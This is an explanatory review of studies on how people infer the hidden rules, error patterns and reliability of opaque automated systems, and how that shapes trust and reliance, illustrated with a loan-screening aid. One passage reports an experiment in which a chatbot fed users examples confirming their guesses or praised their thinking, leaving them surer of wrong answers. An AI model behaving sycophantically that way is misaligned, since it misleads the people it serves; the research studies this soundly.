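# How well people infer the hidden rules of opaque automated systems, and how inference relates to trust

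## What it means to infer a system's hidden rules

Users of an opaque automated system can see its outputs but not its rules. Familiar examples are credit scoring and programs that rank job applicants. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, point out that some owners keep their algorithms secret, for instance in lending and hiring, while other algorithms are not secret but are too complex for a layperson to follow. Either way, a user who wants to know the rule usually has to infer it from the system's behaviour. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how well people do this, and whether it makes them better at deciding when to follow the system.

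A bank might use a loan-screening aid that declines applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income, unless they have held a job for over five years. A loan officer reads each application alongside the aid's verdict (approve or decline) and makes the final decision. Nobody has told her about the 40% or the five years. The aid's hidden rule is this undisclosed relation between its inputs and outputs.

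Suppose also that the aid's mistakes follow a pattern. It declines newly qualified doctors because they often have heavy student debt and have only just started work, but at this bank they all repay. Its verdicts on all other applicants are correct.

### Rule, error boundary and reliability

The officer could learn the aid's rule, which would let her predict its verdicts. She could learn its error boundary, meaning the conditions that separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Or she could learn its reliability, meaning how often it is right. She could learn one of these without learning the others.

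An officer who has worked out both the 40% limit and the five-year exemption can predict every verdict and still not know which applicants will repay. A second officer may have noticed that the aid keeps rejecting young doctors who would have been good customers. He correctly overrules it on doctors but cannot predict its verdict on a taxi driver who owes 45% of her income. A third officer has read in the manual that the aid is "90% accurate" and knows nothing else about it. Even that figure holds only for a particular mix of applicants. If 10 applicants in 100 are indebted new doctors, the aid is right 90% of the time. At a branch beside a teaching hospital, where 30 in 100 are indebted new doctors, the same aid is right 70% of the time.

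Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built this separation into a game. Players on a simulated assembly line judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. The experimenters generated the line between defective and sound objects at random and did not intend players to learn it, but players could learn when Marvin erred. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and pressing a "compute" button to get the right answer earned nothing, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and eventually concluded that the problem was small circles of any colour. From then on she played perfectly, without having to know what made an object defective. Players in general also moved closer to the best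 possible score over the rounds, although Bansal and colleagues had dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers as suspected spam, which probably raised the average.

Knowing a system's error boundary helps only if the errors have a pattern. People can learn to spot systematic errors but not random ones, a distinction drawn in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). If the loan aid's 10% of mistakes fell at random, an officer who is right 80% of the time on her own should always follow it, and she would be right 90% of the time. But the mistakes all involve new doctors, so an officer who knows this can reach 100%.

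Knowing the rule can help her anticipate where the aid will fail, but only when combined with other knowledge. If she sees that the aid uses debt and years in work but not occupation, and she already knows that doctors repay, she can deduce that it will fail on them before she has seen it make a mistake. Without that knowledge, she can use the rule only to predict the aid's output. This deduction is much of the reason for working out a system's rule, so it matters whether people actually make it.

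### Mental models

The officer's mental model of the aid is whatever she believes, true or false, about how it works and what it will do. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes a functional model, which covers what a system does and how to use it but not how it works in detail, from a structural model, which includes how and why it works. The researchers told every participant in their study that a music recommender would try to play music by similar artists, which is functional knowledge. Half the participants also learned how the program found similar artists using a standard measure of how important a word is in a text.

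For the loan aid, a functional model might be "heavy debt gets people declined, and a long time in work helps". That is good enough for most of the day's files, but it fails on an applicant who owes 80% of his income and has six years in his job. The officer would probably guess "decline", whereas someone who knew that the exemption cancels the debt limit outright would say "approve". However, people can recover only some of a system's structure from its behaviour. The verdicts would look the same whether a programmer typed in the 40% figure or a learning algorithm arrived at it from old loan files.

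The obvious way to test a mental model is to show people new cases and ask what the system will do. The share they get right is their prediction accuracy. Mueller and colleagues recommend combining prediction tasks with interviews to study mental models, and the loan aid shows why. Suppose an officer believes that the aid declines everyone above 40% and has never noticed the exemption. If one applicant in twenty combines heavy debt with a long-held job, she will predict 95% of verdicts correctly even though she knows only half the rule. Other researchers score what people say about the system. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, for instance, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones.

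### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trusting a machine from relying on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on an automated aid's verdict. Lee and See connect the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

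How much people rely on an automated system often doesn't match how much they trust it, because circumstances also affect what they do. A loan officer with forty files on her desk may accept verdicts from an aid she thinks poorly of. She may also think highly of the aid and still decide the largest loans herself, because a mistake there would cost too much. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) lists time pressure and high stakes among the reasons behaviour is a poor measure of trust. The size of the gap will vary between studies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire answers about trusting and relying on an AI system correlated at .425 with how often they followed its advice, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

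Reliance can also improve while trust stays the same. In the experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), telling people where an AI performed well or badly improved their joint performance with it in some settings, but did not significantly change their ratings of trust in it. In the loan example, an officer might start overruling the aid on doctors but still give it five out of seven on the trust questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

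Theories differ on how trust depends on understanding. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe an older account in which trust begins with an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system. On that view, an officer who cannot work out the rule has little to base her trust on. Lee and See, by contrast, argue that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding is impractical, so it partly substitutes for understanding. The rule still matters in their account, because they suggest that trust can rest on how the automation operates, as well as on what it does or why someone built it, and that people infer one of these from another. An officer who has watched a hundred sensible verdicts may therefore conclude that a sensible rule lies behind them. With this aid, she would be mostly right but would be wrong about how the rule treats doctors.

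Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust can lead to what they call misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a malfunctioning navigation system in control for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. The loan officer needs to know the error boundary because her trust should differ between shop assistants and new doctors, and calibrating it to an overall average would miss that difference.

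### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The most direct measures are two rates:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Schemmer and colleagues object that these rates mix up two situations. If the officer ends up declining a good applicant on the aid's advice, perhaps the aid talked her into it, or perhaps she would have declined him anyway. To tell which, an experimenter has to hide the verdict at first, record her own answer, then show the advice and let her revise. Schemmer and colleagues then count only the cases where her first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

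- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose the officer takes part in such an experiment with 20 applications. Eight come from indebted new doctors, whom the aid wrongly declines. Experimenters often include more errors than users would normally see, so that there are enough to measure.

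| Officer's first answer | Aid's advice | Officer's final answer | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The aid gave wrong advice eight times, and the officer's final answer matched it five times, so her over-reliance rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. It gave right advice twelve times, and she rejected it three times, so her under-reliance rate is 3/12, or 25%. She began with a wrong answer and received right advice five times, and she switched to the aid's answer twice, so her RAIR is 2/5, or 40%. She began with a right answer and received wrong advice four times, and she kept her answer three times, so her RSR is 3/4, or 75%.

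Her over-reliance rate of 62.5% is less alarming than it looks, because in four of the five cases where she followed wrong advice, she had already made the same mistake herself. The aid changed a right answer into a wrong one only once, and her RSR for the same afternoon was 75%. Her main problem with new doctors is that she misjudges them too. Overall, she went from 11 right answers to 12, which is no better than the aid alone. Schemmer and colleagues would not call this appropriate reliance, because they reserve the term for a person and an AI who together do better than either alone.

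Anyone comparing studies has to check how each one defines its terms. Schemmer and colleagues apply "over-reliance" only to the single case in the fifth row, while the others would count five cases. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, ten took the simpler approach and ten took the one with switching ratios. Twenty of the 22 collected the person's own answer first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that this answer also lets researchers calculate how well an ideal combination of human and AI would have done. But collecting it makes the experiment less like the bank, where the officer sees the verdict from the start.

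The two ratios need to be read together. In a 2023 experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a text classifier that was set up to be wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants resisted wrong advice about 72% of the time (RSR) and switched to right advice about 30% of the time (RAIR). Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants still switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. That looks much more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

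When the classifier also highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to about 39% while RSR barely changed, which hints that people were telling right advice from wrong. Later results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) are less encouraging. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The explanations' effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

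### Three open questions

To test whether telling people to look for the rule helps, an experimenter can give some loan officers an inference instruction ("work out how this aid decides"), give others none, and compare how well each group predicts new verdicts. The instruction might make officers notice the job exemption. It might equally make no difference, if people look for rules anyway, or lead them to look for patterns that aren't there.

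Counting a person's stated inferences, the claims about the rule that they say or write down, may not show researchers how well that person understands the rule. One officer writes that debt counts against applicants, that renters do badly and that older applicants do well, which makes three inferences. Another writes a single sentence containing the 40% limit and the five-year exemption, which counts as only one inference even though it is more precise.

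Inference effort is the time and mental work a person puts into finding the rule, and it can affect both trust and reliance. An officer who spends a week studying the verdicts may come to trust the aid more because its rule is simple and reasonable, or less because she has found out about the doctors. She may also start overruling it in the right cases without trusting it any more or less.

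## Experiments on predicting an unexplained system

A loan officer who gets no explanation of her bank's screening aid can infer its rule only from past verdicts, which are rarely enough to identify it. Suppose applicants differ only in whether they have heavy debt, whether they have held a job for over five years, and whether they rent. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant. A rule approves or declines each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the aid applies its rule without exception, each new kind of applicant she sees eliminates half of the remaining rules. After five kinds, 2³ = 8 rules remain. For each of the three kinds she hasn't seen, four of these rules approve and four decline, so she still can't tell which verdict the aid will give.

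More features make the problem far worse. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 kinds of applicant, and the number of possible rules has 309 digits. Nobody can narrow that down by elimination. To predict anything about an unfamiliar applicant, the officer has to find some rules more plausible than others before the evidence separates them, and most people would start with simple ones. Suppose she has seen these five:

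| Heavy debt | Over five years in job | Rents | Aid's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Decline |
| Yes | No | No | Decline |
| No | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| No | Yes | No | Approve |
| No | No | Yes | Approve |

The rule "heavy debt gets people declined" fits all five rows, but so does the true rule, which exempts people with long-held jobs. If she prefers the simpler rule, she will be right about one of the three remaining kinds of applicant and wrong about the other two, who are heavily indebted but have long-held jobs. Her preference is reasonable, since without one she could only guess. But it means that how well people predict a system depends heavily on whether its designers happened to build the sort of rule people expect.

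### Predicting a social media feed

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tried to work out what sort of rule that is. They proposed that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it has three properties:

- It is available, meaning that the concept behind it comes easily to mind for someone looking at its output. Likes are available because every post displays them. The number of bananas the author ate that day is not.
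- It is compact, meaning that its behaviour amounts to a single concept. Several features can count as one if people already bundle them together, as they do with likes, views and retweets under the name "engagement".
- It is aligned, meaning that a person who applies the concept gets the same answers as the algorithm. A feed that puts funny posts first would fail this for anyone with a different sense of humour.

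The properties match three things a person has to do: notice what the algorithm responds to, fit it into a mental model, and apply that model to new cases. None of the properties concerns how complicated the computation is. A language model that scores writing quality has a huge number of parameters, but people already have a concept of good writing and may well agree with its scores.

To test this, the researchers built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X and recruited 1,250 Americans, about 50 for each algorithm. Each participant saw a feed of 12 posts, six from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and could add more posts. Participants were told to "try to figure out what the algorithm is doing," and there was no comparison group without this instruction. They then answered ten practice questions, choosing which of two posts the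 algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. Finally, they answered 30 test questions of the same kind without feedback, on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Five of the algorithms had all three properties. They put the posts with the most likes, the newest posts, the most toxic, the most factual in presentation, or the best written first. Participants predicted these five correctly 85% of the time on average, against 54% for the other twenty. They predicted even the least predictable of the five more accurately (79.6%) than the most predictable of the twenty (61.6%).

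Some of the twenty were very simple to compute. One counted first-person pronouns, and another measured the share of a post's punctuation that was commas, which hardly anyone would think to check. Others combined familiar features in unusual ways, for example by ranking well-written posts high if they had more than the median number of likes and low if they didn't. To break alignment, the researchers sorted posts by likes and then randomly swapped some. In the statistical analysis, only the combination of all three properties reliably helped, multiplying the odds of a correct prediction about sixfold.

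These results show that complicated systems can be predictable and simple ones baffling, but they give weaker support to the claim that the three properties are exactly what is needed. The link between alignment and predictability is partly true by definition, since alignment means that a person who knows the concept will agree with the algorithm. The researchers also decided which algorithms had which properties, and they rated each property only as yes or no. Every test question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Real feeds contain many posts that are ranked closer together, and 85% would be hard to reach on those.

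### Right predictions from wrong models

After the test, participants described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked. Two researchers scored each description from 0 (no match with the true rule) to 3 (a complete match). Participants who scored 3 predicted correctly on 97.5% of the test questions, and those who scored 2 did so on 90%. Those who scored 0 averaged 55%.

Finding the rule was hard, and only 133 of the 1,250 participants reached either of the top two scores. Of those, 125 were working on one of the five algorithms with all three properties. Popowski and colleagues report that this was 61% of the people given those algorithms, though 125 out of roughly 250 is 50%. For the other twenty algorithms, the share was under 1%. Even when the rule was well suited to human minds, about half the participants could not describe it well, though some may have known more than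 they wrote.

Many people predicted well even though they were wrong about the rule. Participants whose feed ranked posts by likes often said that retweets, replies or views also affected the ranking. In this set of posts, ranking by any of those features gave the same order as ranking by likes for every pair the researchers compared. One woman's algorithm subtracted twenty times the retweets from the likes and divided the result by views. She predicted that the shorter post would rank higher and got 87% right. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns scored almost perfectly by predicting that any post 15, 16 or 17 days old would rank lower. Altogether, 8% of participants answered at least 80% of the test questions correctly using a model that had little or nothing to do with the rule.

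In an earlier version of the experiment, participants predicted an algorithm based on the ratio of likes to views significantly better than chance, although the theory implied they shouldn't have been able to. The researchers found that many had used unrelated rules that happened to agree with the algorithm. When they reran the task with posts that lacked those correlations, accuracy fell. They left the algorithm out of the final study, partly because of the correlations and partly because they weren't sure whether a ratio of two features was compact. That choice is defensible, but it excluded the case that had been hardest to reconcile with their theory.

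The same thing could easily happen at the bank. If most people with long-held jobs also own their homes, an officer who mistakenly believes the aid favours homeowners will still predict its verdicts well. Her predictions will get worse when the bank opens a branch in a city where people with long-held jobs rent. High prediction accuracy is therefore good evidence that someone understands a rule only if the test includes cases where the likely alternative rules would give different verdicts.

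When participants had no idea what the rule was, they relied on their expectations of social media. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used engagement. Other common mistakes were thinking that posting time (19%) or partisan leaning (17%) mattered. About half of all participants settled on a single feature. More than 50 described starting with a simple idea and adding features when practice questions contradicted it. One ended up with views, retweets, date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but didn't explain how these combined. A list like that is nearly useless for prediction and almost impossible to refute, because some weighting of its items would fit nearly any ranking.

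### Learning when a system errs

A person deciding whether to follow a system's advice cares more about when it will be wrong than about what it will output next. Popowski and colleagues caution that their theory doesn't cover predicting errors, because that may take different knowledge. Bansal and colleagues built an assembly-line game in which players only had to learn when the system would be wrong, and varied how hard the error boundary was to find.

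They varied its simplicity. For some players, the adviser, Marvin, failed on a single combination of features, such as red squares, and for others it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. Players facing one combination earned more. Players also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, even if Marvin's errors still followed one combination. This fits the counting example, since each added feature multiplies the number of patterns a player has to consider.

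Randomness in Marvin's failures also made them harder to predict, especially when Marvin sometimes failed on objects outside the problem group. In the version without randomness, Marvin always failed on the problem objects and never on others. In two other versions, it failed on 85% or 70% of the problem objects and still never on others. Players found these versions harder, but the share making the best choice kept rising. In the last version, Marvin failed on 85% of the problem objects and 15% of all the rest. Players barely improved, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

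People may be unable to learn a boundary with errors on both sides, or the game's payoffs may have discouraged them from using what they learned. If Marvin is right on 85% of ordinary objects, accepting its advice earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the versions where it never failed on them. A player who had worked out the boundary perfectly might still have pressed the "compute" button every time rather than risk a loss for an average gain of 1 cent. With at most 25 workers in each condition, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

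### Learning how often a system errs

If errors have no visible pattern, a user can learn only how often they occur. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) examined how people learn this in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, using data from 240 students in three earlier experiments. The students classified ships on a map with help from an automated aid whose errors were unrelated to the ships' features. After each ship they learned whether the aid had been right, and then estimated the probability that its next classification would be correct. In most conditions the aid's true reliability changed without warning, for instance from 95% to 55% and back.

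On average the estimates moved towards the true figure, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. They also jumped about with the latest result. To find out what process would produce this pattern, the researchers fitted eight mathematical models to each student's series of estimates. Two of the models use a standard formula from research on learning:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

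The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The model that fitted best overall uses this formula to keep two estimates at once, one with a slow learning rate and one with a fast one. In this model, a person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed.

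Suppose a student's slow and fast estimates both start at 80%, with a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.4 and a threshold of 30 percentage points, all close to typical fitted values. After one error the slow estimate is 78% and the fast one is 48%. The gap is just under 30 points, so she reports 78%. After a second error in a row the estimates are 75% and 29%. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so she reports 29%. Then the aid gets one right, the fast estimate recovers to 57%, the gap narrows to 19 points, and she reports 76%.

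That is a poor way to estimate an aid's reliability if the reliability never changes. Someone who had seen 75 correct answers in 100 and kept count would lower their estimate from 75% to about 74% after another error. But a person who keeps count is slow to notice when an aid breaks down, and the aid's reliability did change in most of these conditions. Among students for whom one model clearly fit best, the model that keeps count, weighing all past cases equally, was the best fit for at most 9% in any condition.

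The two-speed model gave the best fit in seven of the eight conditions, and one unusual student accounted for the exception. Individual students varied much more. Among those whose estimates clearly favoured one model, the share best fitted by a model with no learning ranged from 7% to 47% across conditions. Some of these students may not have been trying, since they took part for course credit. The slider reset to 50% before every estimate, which could have pulled answers towards the middle, but Strickland and colleagues reached much the same result when they allowed for biases in how people report probabilities.

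### Reinterpreting an AI's confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The score can help users spot wrong answers, but it may be systematically too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this bias. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and its confidence score, then judged whether the AI was right and received immediate feedback. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

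The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but the link between its confidence and its accuracy differed. In the overconfident condition, answers with 60% confidence were usually wrong, while in the underconfident condition, answers with 40% confidence were usually right. In the reversed condition, the AI had low confidence in its right answers and high confidence in its wrong ones. Someone who knew the pattern could have scored about 97%.

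| Condition | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence, and by the end they did as well as those in the standard condition. In the reversed condition, participants began below chance because they took high confidence as a good sign, and 44% never learned the pattern, meaning they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% fell short by that measure in each of the other conditions.

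Li and Steyvers describe what participants believed with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right. The participant's general trust in the AI is b, and w is how much weight the participant gives to its stated confidence. Someone who takes the stated confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Participants started with averages of about 0.6 for b and 0.7 for w, so they thought an answer with 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time. After each trial, b and w shifted in proportion to how wrong the participant's expectation had been, much as the students' estimates of the ship aid did.

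In the reversed condition, the successful learners ended with an average w of −2.15, so they had come to treat high confidence as a bad sign. The others ended at 0.01. They no longer believed high confidence was a good sign but hadn't learned that it was a bad one, so they treated the score as meaningless.

The reversed rule is no more complicated than the standard one, since both use one number and one cut-off. It was hard because people didn't expect it, which fits the finding that hardly anyone noticed when a feed favoured commas. But the task lasted only about nine minutes and paid a cent per correct answer, so some of the 44% might have worked out the rule with more time or more incentive. Immediate feedback, however, made the task unusually easy, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

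### Testing only the cases that fit

In these experiments the researchers controlled what people saw. A user who can choose her own cases, for example by entering invented applications into the loan aid, could learn much faster if she picks informative ones. Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960) is the classic demonstration that people often don't pick informative cases. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. A typical guess was "even numbers going up by two", and a typical test of it was 8-10-12. The rule was only that the numbers had to increase, so every triple that fitted the guess also fitted the rule, and participants could keep getting a yes without learning that their guess was too narrow. Testing 1-2-3 would have shown them that it was.

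Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in *Confirmation, disconfirmation, and information in hypothesis testing* (1987) that testing cases that fit one's guess is often sensible, even though it looks like an error of reasoning, particularly when the thing one is looking for is rare. Suppose the loan aid declines 50 applicants in 1,000. An officer's guess also picks out 50, but the aid declines only 30 of those. If she checks someone she expects the aid to decline, she has a 20 in 50 chance (40%) of discovering that her guess is wrong. If she checks someone she expects it to approve, the chance is 20 in 950 (about 2%). Checking a case that fits her guess is therefore almost twenty times as likely to expose a mistake.

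The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, as it was for Wason's participants. Suppose an officer believes that the aid declines everyone with heavy debt, which is too broad. If she keeps testing people with heavy debt, she will eventually try one with a long-held job, see an approval, and discover the exemption. But if she believes that the aid declines only renters with heavy debt and a short time in work, her guess is too narrow. Every such renter she tests will be declined, so she has to try a homeowner with the same debt and work history to find her mistake.

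The player in Bansal and colleagues' game who at first blamed small red circles had also guessed too narrow a rule, since Marvin failed on small circles of every colour. She corrected it because small blue circles kept coming down the line without her having to choose them.

People lose that protection if a chatbot chooses examples to fit their guesses. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover the rule behind 2-4-6 in conversation with GPT-5.1. The rule this time was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, then did both again after each of two new triples from the chatbot. They never chose a triple themselves, so the differences between groups came from the chatbot's behaviour and not from how participants searched.

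| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave triples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave triples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions about triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Another group of participants used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

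Batista and Griffiths use Bayes' rule to explain why examples of this kind don't help even a perfectly rational person who assumes that they are a fair sample. Let p(h) be the probability that a person settles on guess h, and suppose the chatbot then draws an example d from that guess. Bayes' rule gives the person's new belief in any guess as p(d|h)p(h), divided by the total probability of d across all guesses. Because the chatbot draws its examples from the guesses people make, each example appears with that same total probability. Averaging over all the examples therefore cancels the two quantities and leaves p(h). Across many people, belief does not move towards the truth on average, but each person keeps seeing examples that fit their initial guess and grows surer of it.

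People shown random triples found the rule most often, and the gap is too large for dropouts to explain. About 16% of that group left before the final confidence rating, but even if all of them had failed, the discovery rate would still be about a quarter. People shown triples that contradicted their guesses did less well than one might expect, and their advantage over people shown confirming triples (14.1% against 8.4%) could be chance. Perhaps the contradicting triples ruled out too little. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but not "even numbers going up", which is also wrong. Most people shown random triples also failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so at least they knew that they hadn't found the rule.

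### Anchoring on early cases

Even a fair set of cases can mislead people if the first few affect how they interpret the rest. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, asked people to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of policies, using a search tool with a neural network that recognised activities in cooking videos. Everyone checked the same policies, but some people began with those the tool handled well and others with those it handled badly.

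People who first saw the tool's strengths made significantly more errors than people who first saw its weaknesses, because they accepted its answers too readily. The second group underrated the tool and relied more on their own checking. The first group had a more accurate picture of what the tool could do, but this was because they knew its strengths better, and avoiding its mistakes depends on knowing where it fails.

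A larger and more recent study found much weaker effects of order. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the AI's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%, so overall accuracy was 60% for everyone. The order had a small effect on how closely people followed the AI's boxes and none on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was. In the second experiment, where the change came between two separate sessions, the order had no effect on how closely they followed the boxes.

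Differences between the tasks could account for this. Pesenti and colleagues note that the people checking kitchen policies chose which videos to inspect and couldn't correct the tool. Someone who already trusts the tool may open fewer videos and so miss the errors that would change her mind. A person looking at a box can usually see whether there is a face in it, whatever she thought of earlier boxes. The students who rated the ship aid learned the right answer every time, and their estimates leaned towards the latest result rather than the earliest ones. First impressions probably last longest where checking takes effort and nobody tells the user the right answer. These conditions are more typical of a loan officer's job than of most experiments.

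## Psychology experiments that tell people to look for the rule

Popowski and colleagues told everyone in their experiment to work out the feed's algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without that instruction. Psychologists have compared people with and without such an instruction since the 1970s, using letter strings, an imaginary factory and alien robots instead of software. The instruction improved performance in some of these experiments, made no difference in others, and worsened it in a few.

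### Strings of letters

An artificial grammar is a set of rules for putting letters in order. A tiny one might require a string to begin with T or VX, continue with any number of Ps (or none), and end with S. It allows TPPS and VXPS but not TXPS. The grammars in experiments have more branches and loops, and few people could write one out after seeing a couple of dozen examples.

In *Implicit learning of synthetic languages* (1976), Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings from such a grammar. He told some of them only that this was a memory task, and told the others that the letters followed rules and that finding the rules would make memorising easier. Everyone then judged which new strings obeyed the grammar. The people who had looked for rules took longer to memorise the strings and judged the new ones less accurately. They also seemed to have invented rules that weren't in the grammar.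 Reber concluded that people can learn complicated structure without trying to, and that deliberately looking for it can make them learn it less well.

Other researchers couldn't repeat the result. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) and Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) each compared people told to search for the rule with people told to memorise strings, and found that the two groups judged new strings about equally well.

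One possible reason is that both groups learn which letters appear side by side. People typically classify about 65% of new strings correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and they may not need the grammar to do that. Anyone who remembers the pairs can reject TXPS, because no legal string contains TX. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, argued that conscious knowledge of such pairs could account for people's judgements. They trained one group on whole strings and another only on the pairs, and the two groups judged most kinds of new string about equally well. But knowing the pairs wouldn't help anyone reject PPS, which breaks the tiny grammar even though both its pairs are legal.

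Telling people to look for rules can also help if the structure is easier to see. When Reber, Kassin and colleagues (1980) arranged the strings to display the grammar's structure, people who looked for rules did better than people who didn't. Looking for rules was a disadvantage when the same strings appeared in a jumbled order.

Mathews and colleagues (1989) used a grammar in which letter pairs were useless. Each string had eight letters, and each letter in the first half determined the letter in the same position in the second half. For instance, a T in first place required an X in fifth place. People who had to find and correct mistakes in strings learned this grammar much better than people who only had to hold strings in memory. With an ordinary grammar, people learned about the same amount from either task. The people correcting strings also got feedback on their guesses about what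 was wrong, so searching for the rule may explain only part of their advantage.

### The sugar factory

People learning a grammar only look at examples, whereas someone running a system also affects what it does next. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent studied this in 1984 with a simulated sugar factory. In each round the participant chose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200 people and then saw how much sugar the factory had produced, between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. The aim was to reach 9,000 tons and stay there. With the workforce in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, the hidden rule was:

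new output = 2 × workforce − previous output + random term

The random term was −1, 0 or 1, and the computer kept output within its limits. Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons, and a player hires 900 workers three times in a row:

| Round | Previous output (tons) | Workforce | Calculation | New output (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 900 | 2 × 9 − 6 − 1 = 11 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 900 | 2 × 9 − 11 + 0 = 7 | 7,000 |
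| 3 | 7,000 | 900 | 2 × 9 − 7 + 1 = 12 | 12,000 |

The same workforce produces 11,000 tons, then 7,000, then 12,000. After round 2, output is 2,000 tons below target, and the player needs to cut the workforce to raise output. With 800 workers, the factory would produce 2 × 8 − 7 = 9, or 9,000 tons on average. Most players would expect more workers to make more sugar, so they would probably make the mistake of hiring. Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked.

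Berry and Broadbent (1988) tested when searching for a hidden rule helps by varying how easy the rule was to notice. Participants chose how friendly to be to a simulated person and tried to bring its replies to a particular level of friendliness. In the easier version, each reply depended on what the participant had just said, while in the harder version it depended on what the participant had said one round earlier. Telling people to look for the rule improved their control in the easier version and worsened it in the harder one.

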